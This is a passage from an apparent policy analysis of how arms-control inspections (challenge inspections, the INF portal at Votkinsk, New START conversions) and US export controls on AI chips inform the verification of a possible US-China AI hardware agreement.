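Intelligence agencies also object to challenge inspections because a request must include the information behind the suspicion, and Council members pass what they hear on to their governments. Tucker suggested that this was why the United States never challenged Iran. But the treaty sets no standard of evidence, and the accusing state can withhold its sources. Secrecy also does not explain why no state requested a challenge inspection in Syria, where thousands of videos of attacks were public. Protecting sources could matter a good deal for AI hardware if the evidence came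 from an informant in a chip company or from intercepted messages.

A challenge request could also provoke retaliation, as Iran's response in 2003 suggests an American request would have done. Greengarden proposes that several countries make the request jointly, and expects the Council to reject a retaliatory request as frivolous. That rejection is doubtful, because the three-quarters majority needed to block a request protects bad requests as well as good ones. A country could get a retaliatory request through with the support of ten Council members, not counting itself and the country it accuses. The United States and China would each have hundreds of valuable sites exposed to inspection, so both may prefer not to make the first request.

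Powerful patrons are a weaker explanation for the lack of challenge inspections than people often suppose. Russia defended Syria, but it had only one vote in a Council that needs 31 to stop an inspection. A patron can also protect its client by vetoing penalties or obstructing work on other issues, and that may have been enough to protect Syria. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, however, the suspect would usually be a great power itself.

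Lastly, governments had milder options. They could ask for clarification, accept a technical visit, or have the Council order extra inspections, as it did at Barzah. China, Iran and Russia have held that a government must exhaust such consultations first. The Convention's text does not support this view, because the negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible" and added that consultation does not affect the right to a challenge. Still, many governments would take a request without prior consultation as an insult, but consulting first gives a violator ten days or more of warning.

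A lack of money may now also deter governments from requesting a challenge inspection. A government may ask the Director-General in advance whether the Secretariat is ready to act, and the answer in late 2026 might not be reassuring. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). In 2002, at least, the budget had no separate line for challenge inspections, so each one would have used money meant for routine work.

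Of these explanations, fear of an inconclusive result, combined with easier options, seems to fit the record best. Secrecy fits the case of Iran, patronage fits Syria at most, and fear of retaliation is hard to test because nobody admits to it.

### Whether an unused right deters

Supporters of the mechanism can reply that it has worked as a deterrent. A government that knows inspectors might come to any building may decide not to build a weapons plant, and that success would leave no trace. The absence of requests is equally consistent with this and with nobody taking the threat seriously. Developed countries, Britain in particular, have argued that the threat stays credible only if governments request inspections fairly often. India has objected that entering another's house should not be a casual activity. In 2002 the experts in Washington thought that one or two inspections a year would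 be healthy.

The chance of punishment is roughly the chance that someone requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspection finds proof. If the first is 10% and the second 30%, the chance of punishment is about 3%, and by Avenhaus's condition for deterrence the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the gain. The record provides little evidence about how likely a request is. No one requested an inspection of any of the four countries that faced serious public accusations. If the accusations were independent trials, that would be consistent with a true chance of a request anywhere from zero to about a half.

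Better evidence of deterrence would have to come from inside a government. Minutes might show that officials cancelled or moved a project because they feared a challenge inspection, or that they discussed the risk and dismissed it. The Syrian documents that the OPCW now holds are probably the best place to look. The right to demand an inspection did not deter Syria, which went on using chemical weapons for years during its civil war even though any other member could have demanded one. Governments with more to lose may behave differently.

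### Compulsory access in Iraq

Iraq in the 1990s shows what inspectors can do when the host has no such protections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made inspection a condition of the ceasefire and ruled that economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. UN Special Commission inspectors could go to any site without giving notice or negotiating a perimeter. The IAEA, which handled nuclear inspections, found a secret weapons programme in undeclared buildings at a complex where it had been inspecting declared ones. The Commission oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

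Even so, Iraq delayed inspectors and hid evidence. In September 1991 its soldiers held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq did not admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents until August 1995, after the man who had run its weapons programmes fled to Jordan. Inspectors had not settled the matter in four years of unlimited access, and his defection did much to settle it.

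The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. A new UN team carried out about 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and Britain did not believe the result and invaded anyway. Their own searches afterwards also found no stockpiles, only old, leftover munitions. The case counts against the idea that a clean inspection restrains the accuser.

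The inspectors in Iraq got their power from a Security Council resolution against a defeated country. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so neither would face inspections on those terms. Inspectors would need their consent for any access.

### Inspections that an anomaly triggers

If the accusation is the obstacle, a treaty could let countries request inspections without making one. In 1989, Britain proposed an "ad hoc inspection" that any member could request without alleging a breach, but developing countries rejected it as too close to a challenge inspection. The IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol took a similar approach, giving inspectors access to any place in a country that accepted the protocol, to resolve a question or inconsistency. Asada recommends moving the chemical treaty in this direction and suggests that two friendly countries could begin by inspecting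 each other over some technical question.

Under a 1986 European agreement on military manoeuvres, a government that wanted an inspection had to state its reasons for doubting another state's compliance. By 1994 inspections had become so routine that the states dropped this requirement.

The most recent proposal, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, comes from an Uppsala University research project and uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did.

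From this they propose an AI inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of data on power grids, chip exports and use of cloud services. An anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. They argue that formal challenges go unused when the violator has a great-power patron. The work grew out of a two-day event in April 2026, and they have not yet published their analysis of challenge inspections, so this argument rests on the familiar cases and not on the 99 mechanisms. The figures do support an institutional inspectorate that relies on remote monitoring, at least in the sense that past negotiators chose that design.

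The proposal largely depends on how the triggers are set, which it leaves open. Suppose a treaty covers 100 data centres and the system checks each one daily, for 36,500 checks a year. Suppose also that two owners cheat each year and the system catches 90% of them, so it raises an average of 1.8 correct alarms a year. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates, assuming that each alarm occupies 30 inspectors for a week and that an inspector works 45 weeks a year.

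| False alarms per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 365 | 0.5% | 245 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 | 5% | 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 33% | 4 |

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors in all, so the staffing looks manageable except in the first row. Credibility is the harder problem. If 19 alarms in 20 are false, as in the second row, hosts will soon treat an alarm as a nuisance, and inspectors may too. For half the alarms to be real, the system could err only once in about 20,000 checks. That error rate seems very optimistic for the data Andersson Sundén and colleagues have in mind, because power use and cloud traffic at a commercial data centre change for many innocent reasons.

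A meter at the edge of each pod would work better than power and export data, because it measures the restricted quantity directly. Checking 78 pods at each of 100 sites every day would take about 2.8 million checks a year, and an error rate of one in a million would produce about three false alarms. Most of these would probably come from permitted exceptions, such as loading a new model, which inspectors could check against a log before travelling to the site. Power and export data would remain useful for spotting undeclared sites, which would have no meters.

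False alarms can also make later inspections easier to accept. A host that has had two or three visits that found no violation has less reason to take the next one as an insult, which is how the European inspections became routine. A treaty could encourage this by providing for a first team of only three or four people and by mixing visits prompted by alarms with random ones, so that a visit alone would not imply suspicion. However, a small team on a routine visit finds less than a team of 30 with a mandate to look everywhere.

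An automatic trigger changes only who starts the inspection. The host still controls access, and a great power could refuse an inspection triggered by an algorithm about as easily as one requested by a rival government. The trigger does not get inspectors to the site any sooner either. If they arrived on the Convention's timetable, two to five days after the notice, they might find every cable where it should be, so the meter would need to have kept a record that the owner could not alter.

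## Arms treaties that limited what a weapon could do

Arms inspectors have sometimes had to establish what a machine is able to do. This is harder than checking for a banned chemical, which often leaves traces even in cleaned equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union gave inspectors this job in a 1987 missile treaty, and the United States and Russia did so again in a 2010 treaty. The United States and Russia also argued for years about American launchers in Europe that no Russian inspector ever examined.

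### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A factory in Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the Soviet SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history of the inspections, explains that the two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The main difference was that the SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20. Inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference while the missile was in a closed canister.

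The two governments agreed to permanent monitoring outside the factory. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside it and monitored its exits around the clock, but they could not go inside. Any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through a single gate with one road and one railway line.

The treaty's inspection protocol, in the copy published by the non-profit NTI, sets out the procedure at the factory gate. The Soviet side declared each large shipment before it reached the gate. The inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20. If it was large enough but was said to carry no missile, they could look inside, and the Soviet side had to prove that any large container held no missile. If it carried a permitted missile, they could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year,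 they could also have a canister opened and measure the missile stages inside it. The Soviet side also promised that nothing between the size of a bare SS-20 and the size of its canister would leave the factory, which removed most of the borderline cases.

The eight openings were a weak check on their own. If the factory had shipped 50 missiles in a year and one had been an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 16% chance of finding it. With five SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 60%. The Americans therefore wanted to examine every canister with CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* says the machine imaged two thin slices of the load to rule out an SS-20 stage, either alone or inside the shell of an SS-25 stage. American officials refused to accept painted markings as proof of a missile's type.

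CargoScan was not ready for the first year and a half, and then the Soviet side disputed the procedures for using it. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile reached the gate, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat under constant watch in a building in the American compound for eight days before the Soviet side took it out unscanned. Two more missile cars followed it out that day. According to FAS, the inspectors had looked inside the first canister and checked the other two cars by hand. The US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the factory. By the end of the month, 21 months after the inspectors arrived, the machine was scanning railcars under revised procedures. An AI treaty that relied on a new bandwidth meter could lose as much time unless the parties tested the meter together and agreed on its procedures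 before the treaty took effect.

The INF inspections ended in May 2001, after 13 years. The United States had carried out 851 inspections of all types and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a treaty on long-range weapons. No banned missile is publicly known to have left through the Votkinsk plant's gate.

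Most of the inspectors' tools were simple. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where they checked large cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The equipment list in the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* allows each American team five 30-metre tapes and ten 3-metre ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure of the verification systems under INF, START and New START. That is encouraging, though the record would not include failures that nobody discovered.

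Of all arms inspections, those at Votkinsk most closely resemble a bandwidth cap. The inspectors watched what crossed the factory's boundary and learned little about what happened inside. They saw every shipment, so the factory could not hide one by waiting for them to leave. But at 30 resident inspectors per site, 100 data centres would need 3,000, about 30 times as many as the OPCW has, so meters would have to do most of the monitoring.

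### Converted bombers and submarine tubes

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 800 launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, of which 700 could be deployed. The limit covered missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers. A country could get under the limit by destroying launchers or making them incapable of delivering nuclear weapons.

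The United States converted 56 submarine tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers. Podvig's *New START controversies* (2018) describes how technicians removed the gas generators that eject the missiles from the submarines and bolted the tube covers shut. On the bombers, they removed a connection box and a switch that enables nuclear codes, fitted a plate to block a new switch, and capped the wiring, according to a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

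The treaty required that the other side be able to confirm the result. If a procedure was ambiguous, the converting country had to demonstrate it in an exhibition, and the other side's teams could check again during regular inspections. But the treaty did not say that the exhibition had to convince the other side. In February 2018, Russia declared that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers had lost their nuclear capability. Its main complaint was that the changes were reversible.

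The United States accepted that the changes could be reversed, but replied that the treaty did not require irreversible ones and that Russia could use its inspections to check that nobody had undone them. Podvig at first thought that Russia had the better case, and that the Americans should pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. He softened this view after a reader pointed him to the treaty's protocol, which allows a choice of procedures. One is to make the tube too small for a missile, but removing the gas generator is enough.

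Russia's objection still fit the purpose of the rule. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted launchers not in use so that neither side could hold many in reserve and then quickly exceed the limits, which is known as breakout. A tube that a shipyard can put back into service is such a reserve. The 97 disputed tubes and bombers were about an eighth of the permitted total.

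The two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement but did not issue one, and they still extended the treaty in 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. That removed the basis of the American reply, which depended on Russia being able to inspect. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, it again accused the United States of breaking the numerical limits, among other complaints about American policy and the war in Ukraine.

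Events since New START expired in February 2026 are the best evidence of how reversible the changes made under it were. The US Air Force said it could make all of its B-52s nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) gives the Air Force's estimate for restoring about 30 aircraft as $4.5 million, or $150,000 each, and quotes an official in the bomber programme who called the work "relatively easy". The submarine tubes may be slower to restore. In March the head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes per submarine, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). It is unclear whether this is because the work is difficult or because of a decision not to begin it.

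Nuclear-capable B-52s also carry a pair of antennas on the rear fuselage, which makes them easy to tell apart from the converted ones in photographs. But the antennas are only an indicator. To find out whether a bomber could deliver a nuclear weapon, an inspector would have to examine its wiring, and would learn only the wiring's condition that day.

### Launchers in Romania and Poland

Aegis Ashore is an American missile-defence system with sites in Romania and Poland. The INF Treaty exempted its interceptors, so the dispute over whether the system complied was about the launcher. The launcher is a land-based version of the Mk 41, which American warships use to fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty would have banned a Tomahawk fired from land.

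Under Article VII of the INF Treaty, if a launcher had contained or launched a banned type of missile, every launcher of the same type counted as a launcher of that missile. Russia argued that the Mk 41 was therefore a Tomahawk launcher, even on land. The United States replied that the rule concerned ground-launched missiles, and that it had fired Tomahawks from the Mk 41 only at sea. It also said that the Aegis Ashore sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch them. The legal argument was respectable, but Russia would have had to take the claim about software on trust. INF inspections had ended 15 years before the Romanian site opened, so Russia had no right to inspect it.

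The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land in California, and it flew more than 500 km. The Pentagon said this launcher was not the Aegis Ashore version. The test showed that a Mk 41 on land could fire such a missile, but not how long it would take to adapt the Aegis Ashore sites in Europe. Early in 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the two sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access at two Russian bases. This would have verified which missiles were at the sites without settling the dispute over what the launchers could fire. Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks, and the offer lapsed.

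New START avoided a related problem, launchers whose purpose was ambiguous, by banning one kind of conversion. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) notes that neither side could convert launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for interceptors.

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty mainly over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which it said had flown farther than 500 km. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher and said its range was 480 km. American officials did not attend, arguing that a display could not show how far a missile flew. They were right, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

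An exhibition can settle a dispute of this kind if the other side brings instruments and watches the weapon work. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear tests, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018). A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 American monitors buried a cable near a Soviet device in Kazakhstan and estimated the yield from how fast the explosion crushed the cable. Soviet monitors did the same in Nevada. The two sides then agreed on extra verification measures, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

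### Visible and slow

In these cases, the inspections worked best where exceeding the limit required a change that inspectors could see and that the owner could not make or undo quickly. The earlier formula for random visits can express this with one addition. If $m$ is the chance that an inspector who looks at altered hardware recognises the change, then $\lambda$ visits a year detect a violation lasting $T$ years with probability

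$$1 - e^{-m\lambda T}.$$

Making a change more visible raises $m$, and making it slower raises $T$, because the time needed to make and undo the change counts towards the length of the violation. With twelve visits a year, an obvious change that lasts a month has a 63% chance of discovery. The chance falls to about 6% if the same change lasts two days, and to about 5% if it lasts a month but an inspector would recognise it only one time in 20. A slow change also gives the other side time to respond, which matters as much as discovery when the worry is breakout.

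Inspectors can trace every cable between pods, but operators can change the cabling quickly. A treaty could slow such changes by keeping spare networking equipment off the site and checking deliveries at the gate, much as inspectors did at Votkinsk. Conventional training across a site of 9,984 chips needs thousands of fast links and hundreds of switches, which nobody could bring in unnoticed. These controls would work much less well against low-communication training, which needs only about 13 MB/s per pod. Ordinary office equipment can carry that, and every data centre has a legitimate reason to own some, so the parties would still need a meter or a seal.

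Disabling a feature in firmware, as on many commercial chips, fails on both counts, since the owner may be able to restore it in minutes and the change is invisible. The B-52s raised a similar problem, but with a cost of $150,000 per aircraft. A chip that accepts only firmware with a signature the owner cannot produce is better, but inspectors must then verify who holds the key. Leaving a circuit out of the chip is closer to filling a launch tube with concrete, though inspectors would need a way to examine the chip's interior.

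Radios are visible in principle, but they are small enough to overlook and quick to install. The INF inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold an SS-20, but no comparable threshold exists for radios. The signal-blocking enclosure that Scher and Thiergart suggest is probably easier to inspect, because it is large and an opening in it is easier to find. Some actuators, such as robotic arms, are hard to miss, but cooling systems contain many fans, pumps and motorised valves, so a ban on actuators would need a list of permitted ones for inspectors to check the equipment against.

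### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

This difficulty is greater for weapons that contain AI, because the feature that worries people is usually software. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and that a state could update the software after inspectors leave. They suggest that governments could instead regulate physical features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If the concern is swarms of small drones that attack people, for instance, the rule could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run. Similarly, the INF Treaty was aimed at nuclear missiles but also banned conventionally armed ones of the same range, because inspectors could not easily have told them apart.

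But such a rule also prohibits much that nobody objects to. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states resist giving up weapons of high military value, and since they wrote, small armed drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. A ban on all of them now looks very unlikely, at least among countries that expect to fight. A rule based on observable features can also be too narrow. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas delivered by projectiles, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed.

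Lamberth and Scharre also consider limits built into a weapon's hardware, such as memory that nobody can rewrite, and devices that continuously monitor for software changes. They warn that a monitoring device might raise an alarm over an innocent update just before a conflict. A false alarm from a meter on a data centre would be less dangerous, because it would give the other side less reason to expect an immediate attack.

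Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of governmental experts has had the task of formulating elements of an international instrument, and in November 2026 governments decided to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have opposed a legally binding instrument.

The drafters of a text on autonomous weapons will have to choose between restricting how commanders use the weapons and restricting what the weapons can do. A requirement that a person approve each attack is a use restriction, and a peacetime inspector could at most confirm that the weapon had a control link. The nearest precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which belongs to the same convention. The ban covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre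 count it as a success so far. The ban has no inspections, and a text on autonomous weapons modeled on it would give inspectors very little to measure.

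## Export controls on chemicals and AI chips

Only armed forces buy intermediate-range missiles, but when civilians also want an item, governments have more often limited who may import it than who may own it. These export controls often set numerical limits on what equipment can do. The US controls on AI chips, now more than four years old, are the only large trial of such limits on AI hardware. Because the US wrote them alone and applies them to goods that leave its territory, they are better evidence about how to set a limit and track hardware than about how to inspect a country that has agreed to inspections.

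### Lists, licences and visits after delivery

To control dual-use goods, officials list them by technical properties, such as the concentration of a chemical or the speed of a processor. Anyone who wants to export a listed item has to apply for a licence, stating the buyer, the quantity and the purpose. Officials often also ask for an end-use certificate, in which the buyer promises to use the goods only as stated and not to pass them on.

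No control list is complete, so most countries with export controls add a catch-all clause. It requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer wants them for a weapons programme. The clause is a use restriction, and its effectiveness depends on how well the exporter knows the customer. The list is closer to a capability restriction, because an exporter can check an item against it without knowing anything about the buyer.

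After delivery, officials may visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where the licence says. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. They resemble routine inspections, but no treaty gives the officers a right of entry, so they need the host government's cooperation. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a list that restricts its imports from the United States, and after another 60 days it could move it to a much harsher list. China, which had been holding up checks, began allowing more of them within weeks. A supplier can punish a refusal without proving a violation, an advantage that a government requesting a challenge inspection doesn't have.

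### Diversion of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate trade rule for each of its three schedules. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, for a few purposes such as research and protection, and must normally notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand. Since 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, apart from products that contain very little of them. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government supplies an end-use certificate. Only four countries (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) remain outside the treaty, so the restrictions on non-members now affect little trade.

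Exporting and importing countries both declare their annual trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the OPCW compares the two figures. The figures often disagree, mostly because national authorities count mixtures and shipment dates differently, so a mismatch is weak evidence of diversion. A mismatch in chip declarations would be stronger evidence because chips have serial numbers.

The Australia Group goes further than the treaty. This informal arrangement began in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, keep common lists of chemicals and equipment and license exports under their own laws. If one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical one. The equipment list includes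 capability thresholds. For example, it covers chemical reactors that hold more than 100 but less than 20,000 litres and whose surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of certain corrosion-resistant materials. China and Russia are not members.

Court cases and official admissions give some idea of how well these controls have worked. A Dutch trader sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of a mustard gas ingredient in the 1980s, and a court convicted him only in 2005. Britain told its parliament in 2014 that British companies had exported several hundred tonnes of precursors to Syria in the 1980s, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. Few controls existed at the time. But between 2014 and 2016, when Syria was under close international scrutiny, Belgian companies still shipped 168 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent that Syria had used in its weapons programme, to Syria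 and Lebanon without the licences that EU sanctions required. A court convicted the companies in 2019. UN investigators also reported about 40 shipments of prohibited goods from North Korea to Syria between 2012 and 2017, some of which contained materials suitable for a chemical plant. Licensing by the 42 countries could not stop these shipments because North Korea ignored the rules.

These are only the cases that were discovered, so we cannot estimate the rate of diversion from them. They suggest that controls made buying precursors slower and riskier, and that diversions were usually discovered after delivery, sometimes decades later.

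### Four tests in a little over three years

AI chips are easier to regulate than isopropanol because a handful of companies, most of them American, design the best ones.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send China any chip that exceeded two thresholds at once. The first was for computing. The measure, which later versions of the rule call total processing performance (TPP), is

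$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation},$$

and the threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The second threshold was for connections. A chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. BIS usually refused the licences.

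Nvidia already had two chips over both thresholds, the A100 and the H100. Within weeks it was offering the A800 in China, and later the H800. These were the same chips with the links between chips slowed to 400 GB/s, and they did the kinds of arithmetic that matter for AI as fast as the originals.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s, both directions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position under US rules for China |
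|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

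The Commerce Department rewrote the test in October 2023, explaining that chips just under the old limit could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the link speed threshold and required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, so the second condition catches small chips that are fast for their size. Exporters of slightly weaker chips had to notify the government first. This lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

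Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both tiers. It was much weaker than the H800 for training. But the new test did not limit links or memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s of link bandwidth and faster memory than the H100 has. Memory bandwidth usually determines how fast a model generates answers, and by some estimates the H20 generated them faster than the H100.

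In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This restored link speed as a criterion, alongside memory bandwidth. Three months later the administration reversed itself and allowed the sales (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged hidden functions in the H20, and few of the chips reached China afterwards.

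Nvidia sold what the rules allowed and published the specifications. A company that wants to sell to a large restricted market will design the best product that fits under the limit, so the drafters of a capability restriction should assume that compliant hardware will sit a percent or two below it. They also have to choose what to measure. The 2022 test limited the links between chips but not arithmetic, the 2023 test did the opposite, and in both cases the next chip had the unrestricted quantity at or near its maximum. A treaty could take longer to fix than a US regulation, since BIS needed a year to replace its first test even without having to persuade another government.

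### What the H800's slower links cost DeepSeek

The best evidence on how far the H800's limit restricted training comes from the technical report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published on its V3 model in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are used for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Llama 3.1 405B, which performed roughly as well on many benchmarks, had taken about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, which have links more than twice as fast.

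DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the slow links. They gave each chip its own fast network connection to other servers, set aside 20 of its 132 processing units (15%) to manage traffic, and designed the model so that less data had to move. Some of those 20 units would have been needed for traffic on an H100 too. Much of the saving in chip-hours came from efficiencies that would have helped on any hardware.

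The limit seems to have used up some of DeepSeek's engineering time and perhaps a tenth or so of its computing. Nobody outside the company can measure this loss properly, because there is no matching H100 run to compare it with. DeepSeek's founder complained in 2024 that chip export bans, not money, were his company's main problem, but by then the bans covered the H800 as well. There is also some doubt about which chips DeepSeek had. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. An inspector could have settled this by counting the chips, but no inspector had the right to do so.

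DeepSeek's result shows that a mild limit on connections between chips doesn't work, though it is often taken to show that no such limit does. The 2022 threshold allowed each chip nearly 600 GB/s, about 4.8 million times what Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth cap would allow a whole pod. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips exchanged data constantly over a fast network, which the cap would have made impossible. Research on low-communication training is better evidence of whether a strict limit would work.

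### Licences for the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. BIS put this into its rules in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The new TPP ceiling was more than four times the 2022 threshold.

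One condition requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips' capabilities before export. This is the closest any law has come to a technical inspection of a capability restriction on AI chips. The test shows whether the hardware was within the limit that day, but not what happens to it afterwards. Under the other conditions, sales to China may not exceed half of the volume sold to US customers, and the buyer must keep out military users.

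BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. But the records list all of these chips as approved and not shipped. In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

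Part of the reason was that the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy domestic chips, set up its own import licences. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. A chip that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre is on neither the US nor the Chinese list of chips in China.

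The November 2026 rules on renting chips abroad are use restrictions because they limit who may use a chip remotely. A BIS officer who visited the building housing the chips could not tell from the hardware whether anyone had broken the rules.

By early December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, and Congress was close to tightening the rules again. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chip bills were not yet law. One bill would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US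 chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains when it first surfaced in July.

### End-use checks and smuggling

BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, then a record. The checks covered every kind of controlled American export, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and only some involved chips. BIS has about a dozen export control officers working abroad. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist pointed out that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Oceania, including the large data centre markets of Singapore and Malaysia.

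The same report estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports and a few known cases. The median would fill about 1,100 pods of 128 chips each, enough to matter under any proposed treaty threshold. But BIS approved about six times as many chips for China in six months, so in that period licensing decisions mattered more than smuggling, at least on paper.

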